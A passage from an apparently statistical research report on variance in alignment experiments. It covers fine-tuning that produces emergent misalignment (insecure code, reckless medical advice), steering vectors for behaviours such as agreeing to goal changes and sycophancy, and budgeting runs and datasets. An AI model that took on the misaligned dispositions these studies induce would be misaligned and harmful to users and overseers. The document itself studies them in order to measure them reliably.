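Including the variation among model sizes in the standard error, as one would for the other facets, would be a mistake for three reasons. First, researchers choose sizes from the few that developers release, so the sizes are not a sample from a population. Second, the effect may rise or fall steadily with size, and a standard deviation would not distinguish that trend from scatter. Third, the models that people most want to know about are often larger than any in the study, so the researcher has to extrapolate, and an average over smaller models does not estimate the effect at the larger size.

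Suppose a study measures an effect in models of 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 billion parameters and fits a straight line to the effect against x, the logarithm of size. With n models that scatter around the line with standard deviation s, the standard error of the line at size x₀ is

s √(1/n + (x₀ − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²)

where x̄ is the average of the tested values of x. If s is 5 percentage points, the standard error is 2.2 points at 10 billion parameters, near the middle of the range, and 6.7 points at 1,000 billion. Only three degrees of freedom are left for estimating s, so the 95% interval extends about 7 points either side of the line in the middle and 21 points at the larger size. Even this assumes that the line stays straight. If a behaviour appears only above some threshold, no formula fitted below that threshold will reveal it.

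### Does emergent misalignment grow with size?

Schreiber and Goldstein report the best-known evidence for a trend. They fine-tuned 12 open models, from 4 to 671 billion parameters, on insecure code and on secure code, with two seeds each. They measured the effect as the difference between the insecure-code and secure-code models' average alignment scores, on a scale from 0 to 10. Two models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became significantly more misaligned on both seeds, three on only one seed, and six on neither. The twelfth has a result for only one seed, which was not significant.

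Both models with a consistent effect have more than 200 billion parameters. The correlation between size and effect was 0.67 with GPT-4o included at an assumed 200 billion parameters. Treating the 13 models as independent gives a 95% interval from 0.19 to 0.89. When the researchers fine-tuned on reckless medical advice instead, the correlation was 0.90.

#### What two seeds can show

The division into consistent and inconsistent models depends on a weak comparison. If a model's true effect gives each of two seeds an even chance of reaching significance, half of such models would be significant on exactly one seed even if the seed made no difference. To show that seeds differ, a researcher has to test the difference between their effects.

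The published effects and p-values allow an approximate test, shown below. For two models, the paper reports one p-value only as "below 0.001", so the calculation assumes that both seeds have the same standard error.

| Model | Effect with each seed | p-value of each effect | p-value of the difference between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 and 2.29 | 0.205 and 0.010 | 0.49 |
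| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 and 2.06 | 0.051 and below 0.001 | about 0.14 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 and 1.00 | 0.192 and below 0.001 | about 0.07 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 0.33 and −0.37 | 0.057 and 0.038 | 0.005 |

None of the three models that Schreiber and Goldstein call inconsistent shows a significant difference between seeds. The strongest evidence of a seed difference comes from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which they count among the models without emergent misalignment. It became slightly more misaligned with one seed and slightly less with the other. Among 11 models with two seeds, chance alone would produce at least one p-value as low as Llama's about 5% of the time, so this evidence is also only suggestive.

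The published p-values leave out variation between training runs, and two runs per arm give only a very rough estimate of it. The study therefore doesn't show whether a middling effect in a given model is due to the model's size or to its particular training runs.

#### Size, family and training speed

The correlation depends heavily on the largest models. The effects in the paper's table, together with the figure for GPT-4o, have a correlation of about 0.75 with the logarithm of model size, but this falls to 0.34 without the four models of 200 billion parameters or more. Two of those four are versions of the same DeepSeek model, and the study includes no small DeepSeek model to compare them with. Schreiber and Goldstein acknowledge that the trend could reflect differences between model families.

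Comparisons within a family avoid this problem and give the trend some support. In the Qwen models, the average effect rises from 0.00 at 4 billion parameters to 0.27 and 0.67 in two 30-billion versions, and to 1.12 at 235 billion. The two 8-billion Llama models have effects of 0.07 and 0.20, while the two 70-billion models have effects of 1.53 and −0.02. The gap between the two 70-billion models is larger than any difference that size could explain in that family.

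Training settings are another possible cause. Schreiber and Goldstein used rules of thumb to set a separate learning rate, the size of each training step, for every model. That choice matters, since a much lower rate removed 76.5% of the misalignment in GPT-4o. They also trained all models for the same number of steps, although misalignment appeared at very different times. With one seed, DeepSeek-V3.1 showed no significant misalignment up to step 8 of 40, while Qwen3-30B-Base showed none up to step 32. Larger models may therefore go through the same process faster, in which case smaller ones might become misaligned if trained for longer.

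#### Evidence from smaller models

In contrast, Schreiber and Goldstein also cite Dickson (2025), *The Devil in the Details*, which found that larger models were less misaligned among those with 1 to 32 billion parameters (correlation −0.63, p = 0.07). Those figures imply a sample of about nine models and a 95% interval for the correlation from −0.91 to 0.06. The nine smaller models in Schreiber and Goldstein's study give an interval from −0.42 to 0.82. The intervals overlap widely, so the two studies don't strictly contradict each other, but neither gives good evidence that misalignment rises with model size in this range.

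To reconcile the results, Schreiber and Goldstein propose a threshold of 200 billion parameters, with little misalignment below it and more above. The threshold can't hold for every dataset, because their medical data made all 12 models they tested significantly misaligned. Domingues and colleagues also found an average effect of 0.217 in Gemma-3-4B, which has only 4 billion parameters.

*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) compares six models from one family, Qwen3, ranging from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. It repeatedly trained the models on their own answers and measured the increase in their compliance with harmful requests. The increase was greater at each larger size. If size made no difference, that exact order would occur once in 720 times. However, the smaller models complied more often to begin with, so their compliance had less room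 to rise. Dividing each increase by the maximum possible for that model, as Domingues and colleagues do, would show how much of the trend remains.

With that adjustment, Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship between effect and size in their eight models. The rank correlation is −0.12, but with so few models the interval runs from roughly −0.8 to 0.6. Within a family, effects hardly changed with size. They were 0.217 and 0.220 for the Gemma 3 models with 4 and 12 billion parameters, and 0.236 and 0.197 for the Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion. The two most recently released models had the smallest effects. Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, had an effect of 0.079, about a third of that of either Gemma 3 model. Any extrapolation to a future model has to account for generation as well as size, because a trend fitted to one generation can't be used to predict effects in the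 next.

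## Steering: variation across examples, prompts and models

Steering takes far less compute to repeat than pretraining, where a single run uses hundreds of GPU-hours even for a small model. Steering leaves the model's weights unchanged and adds a vector, a fixed list of numbers, to its internal activity at run time. Building a new vector takes minutes, so researchers can resample the examples used to build it and rewrite its prompts in ways that are rarely practical in fine-tuning studies.

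### How to build a steering vector

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and each layer passes on a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Llama-2-7B, a small model that Meta released in 2023, has 32 layers and 4,096 activations per token. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, introduced a simple way to steer such a model:

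1. Take a multiple-choice question in which one option shows the target behaviour and the other its opposite. Make two copies, each ending with the letter of one option.
2. Run the model on both copies. Record the activations of one chosen layer at the answer letter, and subtract one set from the other.
3. Repeat this for many questions and average the differences. The average is the steering vector.
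4. At run time, multiply the vector by a chosen number, the multiplier, and add it to that layer's activations at every token after the user's prompt. A negative multiplier should suppress the behaviour.

The two copies differ only in the last letter, so most of what is specific to the question cancels. In Llama-2-13B, a multiplier of 1 raised the average probability of the model agreeing to have its goals changed from 0.57 to 0.83, and a multiplier of −1 lowered it to 0.45. The method did not work for sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, where both multipliers slightly lowered the probability of the sycophantic answer.

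Panickssery and colleagues tested each behaviour on 50 questions and chose the best layer using the same questions, which biases the results in the method's favour. This bias is probably small, because Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, used separate questions to choose the layer and also got layer 13 for Llama-2-7B.

Most of the choices behind a steering vector have a counterpart in fine-tuning.

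| Choice | Kind | Counterpart in fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Which pairs to average | Random | The dataset draw |
| The format of the prompts in the pairs | Arbitrary | The generating prompt |
| The layer and the multiplier | Arbitrary, usually tuned | The learning rate and other settings |
| The test items | Partly random | The test items |
| The model | Arbitrary | The base model |

The table leaves out the training seed because computing a vector as a mean difference doesn't use one. The same pairs always give the same vector, so R, the variance between training runs, is zero. D, the variance between dataset draws, remains and is easy to measure. Vectors found by gradient descent or with a trained autoencoder do depend on a seed.

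### Redrawing the pairs

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, compared steering vectors computed from different random draws of example pairs. They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. They found that the vectors for one behaviour varied widely with 5 to 30 pairs but had a similarity above 0.99 with 200 to 500, and they considered further redrawing redundant at that size.

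Braun (2025) describes the same experiments in more detail in a master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. For each of 36 behaviours, Braun drew 25 subsets at each size, from 15 to 150 pairs, and compared each subset's vector with the vector from all 500 pairs. For most behaviours, the similarity passed 0.9 at 100 pairs and 0.95 at 150.

These figures are somewhat too favourable, because every subset's pairs are also among the 500 behind the reference vector. A standard formula from test theory, which predicts the reliability of a long test from that of a single question, gives a correction. If the activation differences from two separate pairs have an average cosine similarity of ρ, then vectors from two separate draws of n pairs should have a similarity of about

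nρ / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If a behaviour's 150-pair subsets reach 0.95, its ρ is about 0.04. Two separate draws of 150 pairs would then have a similarity of 0.86, and two separate draws of 250 would have a similarity of 0.91. Large draws from a dataset of 1,000 questions also share many pairs, which probably explains part of the 0.99.

A change in a steering vector's direction matters only if it changes the effect. *CircuitSteer* (2026), which uses a more elaborate method to build vectors from similar contrast examples, reports vector similarity and effect size for two draws on Gemma-2-2B. The two vectors had a similarity of about 0.90 on a toxicity test and 0.97 on sycophancy. Steering reduced the unwanted behaviour by an average of 0.175 on toxicity and 0.073 on sycophancy, with standard deviations of 0.011 and 0.003. These small standard deviations are weak evidence of stability because they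 come from only two draws. The 95% interval for the toxicity standard deviation runs from 0.005 to 0.35, and its upper end is twice the average reduction.

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) include a larger check in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, which compares 23 methods. For each concept, they draw five training sets of 24 examples, keep the training seed fixed and test on the same 20 prompts. They measure a method's sensitivity to its examples as the standard deviation of the five improvements, averaged over concepts. The design isolates the choice of examples well, but the measure also includes random variation in the sampled answers. If this randomness gives the score of a single answer a standard deviation of 0.5 on their scale from 0 to 2, the average of 20 answers would have a standard deviation of about 0.11, even for a method that built the same vector every time. Researchers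 would have to subtract this sampling variation to learn how much the examples matter.

### Seven prompt formats

Braun and colleagues compared seven formats for the pairs, each combining up to three elements: a filled-in answer letter, an instruction that encourages or discourages the behaviour, and five worked examples. Using Llama-2-7B, they built a vector from 250 questions for each format on each of the 36 datasets, then tested it on 500 other questions.

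Logits are the raw scores that a model gives to possible next tokens. The effect of steering on a question is how much it raises the logit of the answer that matches the behaviour, relative to the logit of the other answer. An increase of 1 multiplies the odds of the matching answer by about 2.7. All seven formats had a positive effect on average, and none was clearly the best. But vectors built from the same questions in different formats had cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86.

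This is partly because the researchers record activations at different points. They record them just after the model reads an answer in formats with a filled-in answer, and just before the model gives one in the other formats. Similarities within each group of formats were all at least 0.25, so the lowest values come from comparisons between the two groups.

*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) adds a mathematical reason why different steering vectors can have the same effect. To a first approximation, adding a vector v changes the model's outputs by Jv, where the matrix J describes how strongly each output responds to each activation. If the outputs don't respond to a direction v₀, then Jv₀ = 0, so v + v₀ has the same effect as v even though it points in a different direction. Infinitely many such vectors exist whenever the outputs respond to fewer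 independent directions than there are activations.

This cannot be the whole explanation, because Braun's thesis found that vectors from different formats affect individual questions differently. Across the 36 behaviours, the average effects of different formats were strongly correlated, often above 0.8, but the correlations across individual questions were much more mixed, and some were negative. Two formats can therefore have the same average effect while helping on different questions.

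### An uncertain average and an effect that varies

Tan and colleagues were the first to analyse how the effect of steering differs between inputs. They built steering vectors for 40 datasets and measured, for each question, how steeply the logit difference rose with the multiplier. In every dataset the slopes varied widely, and some were negative, meaning the vector pushed the model away from the target behaviour. In several datasets this happened on almost half of the questions. Braun and colleagues found this effect on about a third of questions overall, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets.

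Such figures describe how much the effect of steering varies across items, not how uncertain we are about whether steering works. Suppose a vector raises the logit difference by 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 2 across items. If the effects are normally distributed, the vector moves 31% of items the wrong way. The table shows what a researcher would learn from larger and larger tests.

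| Items | 95% interval for the average effect | 95% interval for the share moved the wrong way |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.45 to 1.55 | 18% to 44% |
| 500 | 0.82 to 1.18 | 27% to 35% |
| 5,000 | 0.94 to 1.06 | 30% to 32% |

Testing more items shrinks the standard error of the average effect towards zero, but the effect still varies as much from item to item. The measured share of items moved in the wrong direction settles at 31%, so the average can have a small standard error even when the intervention backfires on nearly a third of inputs.

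The logit difference makes this variation easy to see because researchers read it directly from the model, without sampling noise. Tests with sampled answers can suggest differences that do not exist. If an intervention lowered the rate of bad answers from 50% to 40% on every item, and each arm gave one answer per item, 20% of items would appear to get worse. A shift in logits doesn't always change behaviour, though, because a model that strongly prefers one answer will still give it after a small shift towards the other.

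Some of the variation between questions depends on which letter or word stands for the answer that matches the behaviour. Tan and colleagues balanced their pairs so that "A" and "B" matched the behaviour equally often, as did "Yes" and "No". The vectors still worked better when the matching answer was one particular letter or word, though the favoured one differed between datasets. This accounted for much of the variance between questions in some datasets, while in others most of the variance remained unexplained. A test set in which the matching answer is usually "B" could therefore give a badly wrong estimate of a vector's average effect.

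### Predicting which behaviours a vector can steer

Braun and colleagues propose two measures that a researcher can compute from the training activations before any test. One is agreement, the average cosine similarity between each pair's activation difference and the finished vector. The other is separation. The researcher projects the activations for matching and non-matching answers onto the line through their two averages and computes

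d′ = |difference between the two averages| / √(average of the two variances)

The two groups overlap heavily at a d′ of 1 and hardly at all at 4. Across the 36 behaviours, higher agreement and better separation both went with larger average effects and fewer questions where the effect was in the wrong direction. This makes sense because the method adds the same vector to every input, which should work best if the behaviour corresponds to roughly the same direction in all of them.

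Agreement between activation differences helps to predict which behaviours a given prompt format can steer, but not which format to use. In the thesis, formats that include an instruction or worked examples produce much more consistent differences than the plain format with a filled-in answer. With two of these formats, just ten pairs were enough for a stable vector in most datasets. But the formats with instructions or examples did not steer better on average. Their differences may agree so well because every pair contains the same instruction, whether or not that instruction captures the behaviour. All of this evidence comes from one model and multiple-choice questions.

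### Other models

Tan and colleagues also built vectors for Qwen-1.5-14B. Datasets that were easy to steer in Llama-2-7B tended to be easy to steer in Qwen too, with a rank correlation of 0.77. The correlation fell to 0.59 when they tested the vectors under changed prompts. They conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. The rank correlations only partly support this, because they would be just as high if one model responded half as strongly as the other to every vector.

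*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three other methods on many more models. One of them, DoLa, compares the model's next-word probabilities at the last layer with those at an earlier layer and favours words whose probability has grown, without using a steering vector. DoLa's original results covered only the first generation of Llama models. *Steering off Course* tested it on ten models from seven families. On one score from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, DoLa raised the original Llama-7B from 0.41 to 0.52. Pythia also improved, but most of the others hardly changed, and Qwen-2-72B fell from 0.63 to 0.46.

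The two other methods try to replace worked examples in the prompt with a vector. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. A task vector is a single set of activations that replaces the model's own. The researchers tested both methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, using 11 simple tasks such as antonyms, capitals and translation. These tasks are not about alignment, but the study covers far more models than any comparable one on alignment behaviours. The table shows how many model-task pairs reached a given share of the accuracy the same model gets with five worked examples.

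| Method | At least 50% | At least 90% | At least 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, best settings found | 76% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector | 69% | 35% | 16% |

For every combination, the table shows the result at the best layer, and the second row also uses the best of 64 settings of strength and number of heads, as judged on about 50 test items. Picking the best of many settings by test score favours the methods, so the table's failures are more trustworthy than its successes. The best layer and strength also differed widely between models and tasks.

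A comparison that fixes the layer can therefore be unfair to some methods. Yang and colleagues steered both of their Gemma-2 models at layer 20. In the smaller one, mean-difference vectors raised the score for expressing a concept by 0.31, compared with 0.96 for a written prompt. Tan and colleagues had found that such vectors worked best at layer 14 in the same model. The two studies used different tests, so an earlier layer might not have closed the gap, but the result applies only to layer 20. None of the steering methods Yang and colleagues tested, including those that use learned vectors, produced more of the target behaviour than the prompt did without also causing more side effects.

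### Vectors and features that depend on a seed

Researchers have rerun learned steering methods with different random seeds in only a few studies, mostly outside alignment. *PrivMark* (2026) alters images so that models reveal less private information about them. Its steering vectors are averages, and the only random step is training the network that produces the first version of each alteration. Across seven training seeds, every result had a standard deviation of at most 3.8 points on a 0–100 scale.

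*Topological Steering* (2026) repeated its search for a direction with five seeds, and all five directions separated harmful from harmless requests better than the baseline. However, all five runs used the same data split, and better separation of activations does not necessarily mean better behaviour. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026), which splits a behaviour into several component vectors, tried one additional seed. The same broad themes reappeared, such as hacking and explosives in a safety dataset, but the number of vectors and the specificity of the concepts changed.

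The seed has a larger influence on sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break a model's activations down into thousands of features. Many of these features correspond to recognisable concepts, and each has a direction that can serve as a steering vector. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in their starting weights. They matched features between autoencoders and counted a match as shared if the two directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. On Llama-3-8B, two autoencoders shared only 30% of their features. On the much smaller Pythia-160M, two autoencoders shared 42%, and even with nine autoencoders, about 35% of one autoencoder's features appeared in none of the others.

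A researcher who steers with such a feature might not find it again after retraining the autoencoder. The practical risk may be smaller than these percentages suggest. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that features that recur across seeds carry most of the information that matters for the model's predictions. Unstable features have little individual effect and often respond to rare, superficial patterns in the text. A feature chosen for its strong effect on behaviour is therefore more likely to be stable, although this study did not test steering.

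One can also keep the autoencoder fixed and vary the seed used to fine-tune the model. Researchers fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models on bad medical advice, ranked the autoencoder features by how much the fine-tuning changed them, and picked ten in each model that seemed related to misalignment. In a preliminary check, they repeated the fine-tuning with three seeds. In Llama, 145 of the 200 most changed features were the same for all three seeds, including all ten that seemed related to misalignment. In Qwen, 158 were the same, but only five of the ten appeared for all three seeds, and nine appeared for at least two.

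The cut-off at 200 exaggerates the instability, since a feature can drop from rank 195 to 205 by chance. Of the 100 most changed features for any seed, 93% to 100% were among the top 200 for the other seeds. Fine-tuning on this data seems to change mostly the same features each time. The check does not show whether this holds for other datasets that cause misalignment, or whether another autoencoder would contain the same features.

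### A G study of steering vectors

No study has yet varied all of these facets together, although contrastive activation addition is almost ideal for it. For one model, a crossed design could work as follows:

1. Take the 36 behaviours that Braun used, with 1,000 questions each. Reserve 450 questions per behaviour as test items and 50 for choosing the layer and the multiplier.
2. Divide the other 500 into five separate draws of 100 pairs, and write every pair in all seven formats. This gives 35 vectors per behaviour.
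3. Test every vector on every test item for its behaviour, and record the change in the logit difference from the unsteered model.
4. Estimate the variance components for each behaviour.

| Component | What a large value would mean |
|---|---|
| Items | Some questions resist steering whichever vector one uses |
| Draws | 100 pairs are too few for a dependable average effect |
| Formats | The choice of format changes the average effect |
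| Items × draws | The questions that move the wrong way depend on the pairs |
| Items × formats | The questions that move the wrong way depend on the format |
| Draws × formats | A draw that works well in one format may work badly in another |

Braun's low correlations across individual questions suggest a large interaction between question and format. If so, averaging the vectors from several formats might reduce the number of questions that steering shifts in the wrong direction. If most of the variance instead comes from the questions themselves, a better vector of this kind would not help, and a developer would need a method that adapts to the input.

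Five draws give a poor estimate of the standard deviation for any one behaviour, since the true value could be from 0.6 to 2.9 times the observed one. Pooling the 36 behaviours narrows this range to between 0.90 and 1.13 times, provided the spread between draws is about the same for all of them. The formula for separate draws then predicts how similar the vectors would be with more than 100 pairs.

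The study would test 1,260 vectors. Panickssery and colleagues needed less than five minutes on one GPU to build a vector, and a test on 450 items should take no longer. At ten minutes per vector, the study would take at most about 210 GPU-hours on a 7-billion-parameter model, less than a third of the GPU time for one of Chang and colleagues' pretraining runs. Repeating the design on models from several families, and choosing the layer separately for each model, would show how much the effect varies between models.

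A smaller version should use open-ended answers, because logits on multiple-choice questions are only a stand-in for what a model writes. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026), a study of mathematical concepts, generates each steered text and its unsteered counterpart with the same prompt and random seed, so that only the steering differs. Sharing a seed probably cancels less of the noise as the two texts diverge. For some of its intervals, the paper resamples whole concepts instead of pairs of concepts, because pairs that share a concept are not independent. The 567,000 scores in the proposed study would similarly need to be resampled by whole draws and whole items.

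## Dividing a fixed budget among runs, datasets, prompts and items

A G study like the one proposed for steering vectors estimates the variance components. A researcher who also knows what each run, dataset and answer costs can use the variance formula to find the design with the smallest standard error for a given budget. The examples below use the components of the invented study and assume that a new dataset costs $200 to generate and check, and a training run costs $50.

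### Runs per dataset

If each arm has d datasets with r training runs on each, datasets and runs together contribute 2(D + R/r)/d to the variance of the effect. Let C be the cost of a dataset and c the cost of a run. A budget of B per arm then pays for d = B/(C + rc) datasets, so the contribution is

2(D + R/r)(C + rc) / B

Multiplying out the brackets gives two terms that don't depend on r, one that grows with r (Dcr) and one that shrinks (RC/r). The total is smallest when the growing and shrinking terms are equal, which gives

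r = √(RC / (Dc))

With standard deviations of 4 points between runs and 3 between datasets, r = √(16 × 200 / (9 × 50)), or about 2.7, so the researcher should train two or three models on each dataset and spend the rest of the budget on more datasets. The table shows what $2,100 per arm can buy.

| Datasets per arm | Runs on each | Runs per arm | Standard error from datasets and runs |
|---|---|---|---|
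| 1 | 38 | 38 | 4.3 |
| 3 | 10 | 30 | 2.7 |
| 6 | 3 | 18 | 2.2 |
| 7 | 2 | 14 | 2.2 |
| 8 | 1 | 8 | 2.5 |

The design with the most training runs has the largest standard error because all 38 runs use the same dataset and share its peculiarities. If the claim concerns only that dataset, variation between datasets (D) does not count as error, and the whole budget should go to runs.

Educational researchers have long worked on such problems. Marcoulides (1993), in *Maximizing Power in Generalizability Studies Under Budget Constraints*, looked for the best design when resources are limited. Sanders (1992), in *Alternative Solutions for Optimization Problems in Generalizability Theory*, showed that the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives the best number of levels for each facet. Here, it shows that (D + R/r)(C + rc) is at least (√(DC) + √(Rc))² = 5,000. Three runs per dataset give 5,017 and two give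 5,100, so both are close to the minimum.

This tolerance is useful because hardly anyone has measured D. Suppose a researcher assumes that the standard deviation between datasets is 3 points and plans three runs per dataset. If it is actually 1 point, eight runs would have been best, and the standard error is 11% larger than it could have been. If it is 6 points, one run would have been best, and the standard error is 5% larger.

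A second run on each dataset is worthwhile only if C/c is greater than 2D/R, which is 1.1 here. *The Implementation Lottery* (Ning, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives this threshold and applies it to AI agents that write programs to carry out a research idea. The programs correspond to datasets and their training seeds to runs. Writing and reviewing a program took 2.6 times as long as running one seed in one version of the experiment and 3.7 times as long in another. A second seed would have been worthwhile only at ratios above 13.0 and 9.5, respectively, because most programs scored exactly the same with all three seeds. If a new dataset uses almost none of the budget compared with a run, every run should have its own dataset. *Realized versus Population Reliability* (2026) proves the equivalent result for repeated answers: it is best to collect one answer per question if adding questions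 uses none of the budget.

### When extra items stop helping

To compare all the facets, suppose sampling and judging one answer costs 0.2 cents. A plan with seven datasets per arm, two runs on each, four prompts and 400 items has a variance of 15.3 and a standard error of 3.9 points. The table shows what the researcher would gain from each addition. The costs exclude the work of writing prompts and items.

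| Addition | Extra cost | Fall in variance | Fall per $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight prompts instead of four | $90 | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| 800 items instead of 400 | $90 | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| One more dataset per arm, with two runs | $613 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Five answers per item instead of one | $358 | 0.1 | 0.04 |

The researcher should next add more prompts, then more items, and recompute the table after every change, because each added prompt or item helps less than the one before.

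Items contribute (I + 2A/(drqk))/n to the variance. Once this is less than a tenth of what the other sources contribute, adding any number of items would lower the standard error by less than 5%. That point comes at about 750 items with one dataset, run and prompt per arm, and at about 1,500 in the plan above, so a large test set is more useful in a study with repeated training.

### How many runs an effect needs

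For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 90% power, meaning a 90% chance of detecting a true effect of size Δ, each arm needs

n = 2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × σ / Δ)²

runs, where σ is the standard deviation between them. Kirouane and Petrocheilos applied this to the 4.4 points they had measured with three seeds. An effect of 6.3 points, the largest they had been interpreting, would need 11 runs per arm, and one of 3.2 points would need about 40. Halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of runs. They couldn't afford either number.

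The formula uses the normal distribution, so at around ten runs per arm it underestimates the number needed by about one. Uncertainty about the standard deviation, σ, matters far more. Its 95% interval is 2.3 to 27.7 points, so detecting the 6.3-point effect could take anywhere from 3 to about 400 runs per arm.

When other facets are random too, the total standard error can be at most Δ/3.24, which allows a total variance of 9.5 for an effect of 10 points. A single prompt contributes a variance of 25 by itself, so no number of runs is enough with only one prompt. Eight datasets per arm with two runs on each, eight prompts and 800 items would suffice, for about $5,200. With 16 prompts, six datasets per arm are enough, and the cost falls to about $4,200.

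*Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026) reports a full D study on small agents that learn to find an object in a grid world. The study trained two types of agent with 30 seeds each and tested every agent repeatedly on the same 64 maps. When both types use the same seeds, detecting a 10-point difference in success rate with 80% power takes 11 seeds, and detecting a 5-point difference takes 43. Testing each agent three times instead of once reduces the number of seeds needed for a 5-point difference only from 43 to 36, because most of the variation comes from training.

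The best design depends on the measure and the claim. When the measure is a yes/no verdict on whether an agent had learned the task, testing each agent three times halves the number of seeds needed to detect a 10-point difference, from 93 to 46, because most of the variation comes from chance in testing. If the claim covers new maps, estimating the difference to within 5 points takes 178 seeds instead of 21, and the money would be much better spent on more maps.

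### Cheaper designs and what they assume

#### Sharing seeds between the arms

If both arms use the same seeds, the variance of the estimated effect falls by twice the covariance between their scores, divided by the number of seeds. With equal variances and a correlation of ρ, each run gives as much precision as 1/(1 − ρ) independent runs. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, trained tax policies in a simulated economy with and without a basic income. The correlations between matching seeds ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. In one comparison, the 95% interval for the change in wealth inequality ran from −0.052 to −0.027 with pairing and from −0.097 to 0.018 without it.

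Sharing seeds relies on the same seed pushing both arms in the same direction. This is plausible in a simulator, where the seed also determines the economic shocks, but much less so for neural networks after long training. When Jordan slightly changed one weight early in a long training run, the final image classifier disagreed with the unaltered one on 5.14% of test images, compared with 5.19% for classifiers trained with different seeds. In language models, Chang and colleagues detected no correlation from sharing only the starting weights or only the data order. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports the standard deviation in loss across five models per condition: 0.0082 when starting weights and data order both varied, 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied and 0.0072 when only the data order varied.

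Analysing the runs as pairs can also widen the confidence interval. With three runs per arm, a 95% interval extends 4.30 standard errors on either side of the estimate for a paired analysis and 2.78 for an unpaired one, so the paired interval is narrower only if the correlation between paired runs exceeds about 0.58.

#### A small pilot G study

Reveron-Fonseca concludes that a short pilot is enough to choose a design. This is reasonable for dividing a budget, where rough estimates do little harm, but not for setting the total number of runs, because doubling σ quadruples the number needed.

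A pilot with three datasets and two runs on each would cost $900 for one arm. With the invented components, it would give a negative estimate of D about a third of the time. Replacing that estimate with zero, as *DepthBenchCAD* (2026) does when planning audits of generated programs, would be a serious mistake here, because the formula would then put every run on one dataset, which is the worst design in the first table. A researcher should substitute a plausible positive value, such as 2 or 3 points. *DepthBenchCAD* has a sensible way to get whole-number allocations, which is to list every design the budget allows and choose the one with the smallest predicted variance.

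aiEvalR's *The Generalizability-Theory Core* documents an R package for G and D studies over prompts, models and runs. *Mixed Model Generalizability Theory*, by Huebner, Skar and Huang, provides R code for designs with a fixed facet. The Python module in AIMS Foundations' *Source code for torch_measure.metrics.generalizability* (2026) covers only subjects crossed with items, so analyzing runs nested within datasets requires a general mixed-model program such as lme4.

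#### Variance estimates from smaller models

A team might train a small model twenty times and use the standard deviation across those runs to plan a study of a large one. This assumes that the spread between runs is similar at both sizes. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) found that validation loss, which measures how well a model predicts unseen text, varied less in larger models, and that variation between seeds was up to three times as large with high learning rates or small batches. A threefold error in the standard deviation changes the required number of runs ninefold, so the small model's training settings should match the large model's as closely as possible.

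Loss is also an imperfect guide to behaviour. If small models never show a misbehaviour, their runs will all score zero, so they can't be used to estimate the spread of scores in a model that does.

#### Many short runs

Ten short runs can use as much compute as one long run, but they are informative about the long run only if the intervention has the same effect at both lengths. *Staged Factorial Screening for Budget-Constrained Micro-Pretraining* (2026) tested this with 90 pretraining runs, covering six configurations, three training times from 2 to 10 minutes and five seeds. Training time accounted for 60% of the variance in loss and its interaction with configuration for 11%, both more than the seed did. The differences between configurations therefore depended on training time. Short runs are good for discarding poor options, but the size of the effect should be estimated from full-length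 runs.

#### Spreading runs over datasets and prompts

Researchers often repeat one configuration with different seeds. Changing other things at the same time usually gives a better estimate for the same number of runs. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, explain this with the variance of an average of k runs that share some choices:

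V/k + ρV(k − 1)/k

Here V is the variance of one run and ρ is the correlation between runs that the shared choices create. As k grows, the variance of the mean approaches ρV, so averaging more runs never gives a lower variance than averaging 1/ρ independent ones. In the invented study, runs on one dataset have a correlation of 0.36, so the mean of any number of them has a higher variance than the mean of three runs on separate datasets.

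Bouthillier and colleagues measured this on five tasks with models that are small by current standards. It took 1,070 hours to run 100 fully independent repetitions, each with a new search for good training settings. Searching once and then varying everything else took 21 hours. Varying only the starting weights made 100 runs worth at most about two independent repetitions, while varying everything except the settings made them worth between 2 and 100, depending on the task.

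An alignment team could write a new generating prompt for each dataset. The spread between datasets would then include the effect of the prompt's wording, without extra training. The team could not tell how much of the spread came from the wording, but it does not need to know that to report a correct standard error.

### The best of several runs or prompts

Averaging repeated runs reduces error, but reporting only the best run biases the result upward. If scores are normally distributed with standard deviation s, the best of J runs is expected to exceed the average by s times a multiplier that depends only on J. The table shows how much this inflates an intervention's apparent effect, in percentage points, not counting chance variation in the sampled answers.

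| Tries | Multiplier | Best run (s = 4) | Best prompt (s = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 4.7 | 5.8 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 6.2 | 7.7 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 7.5 | 9.3 |

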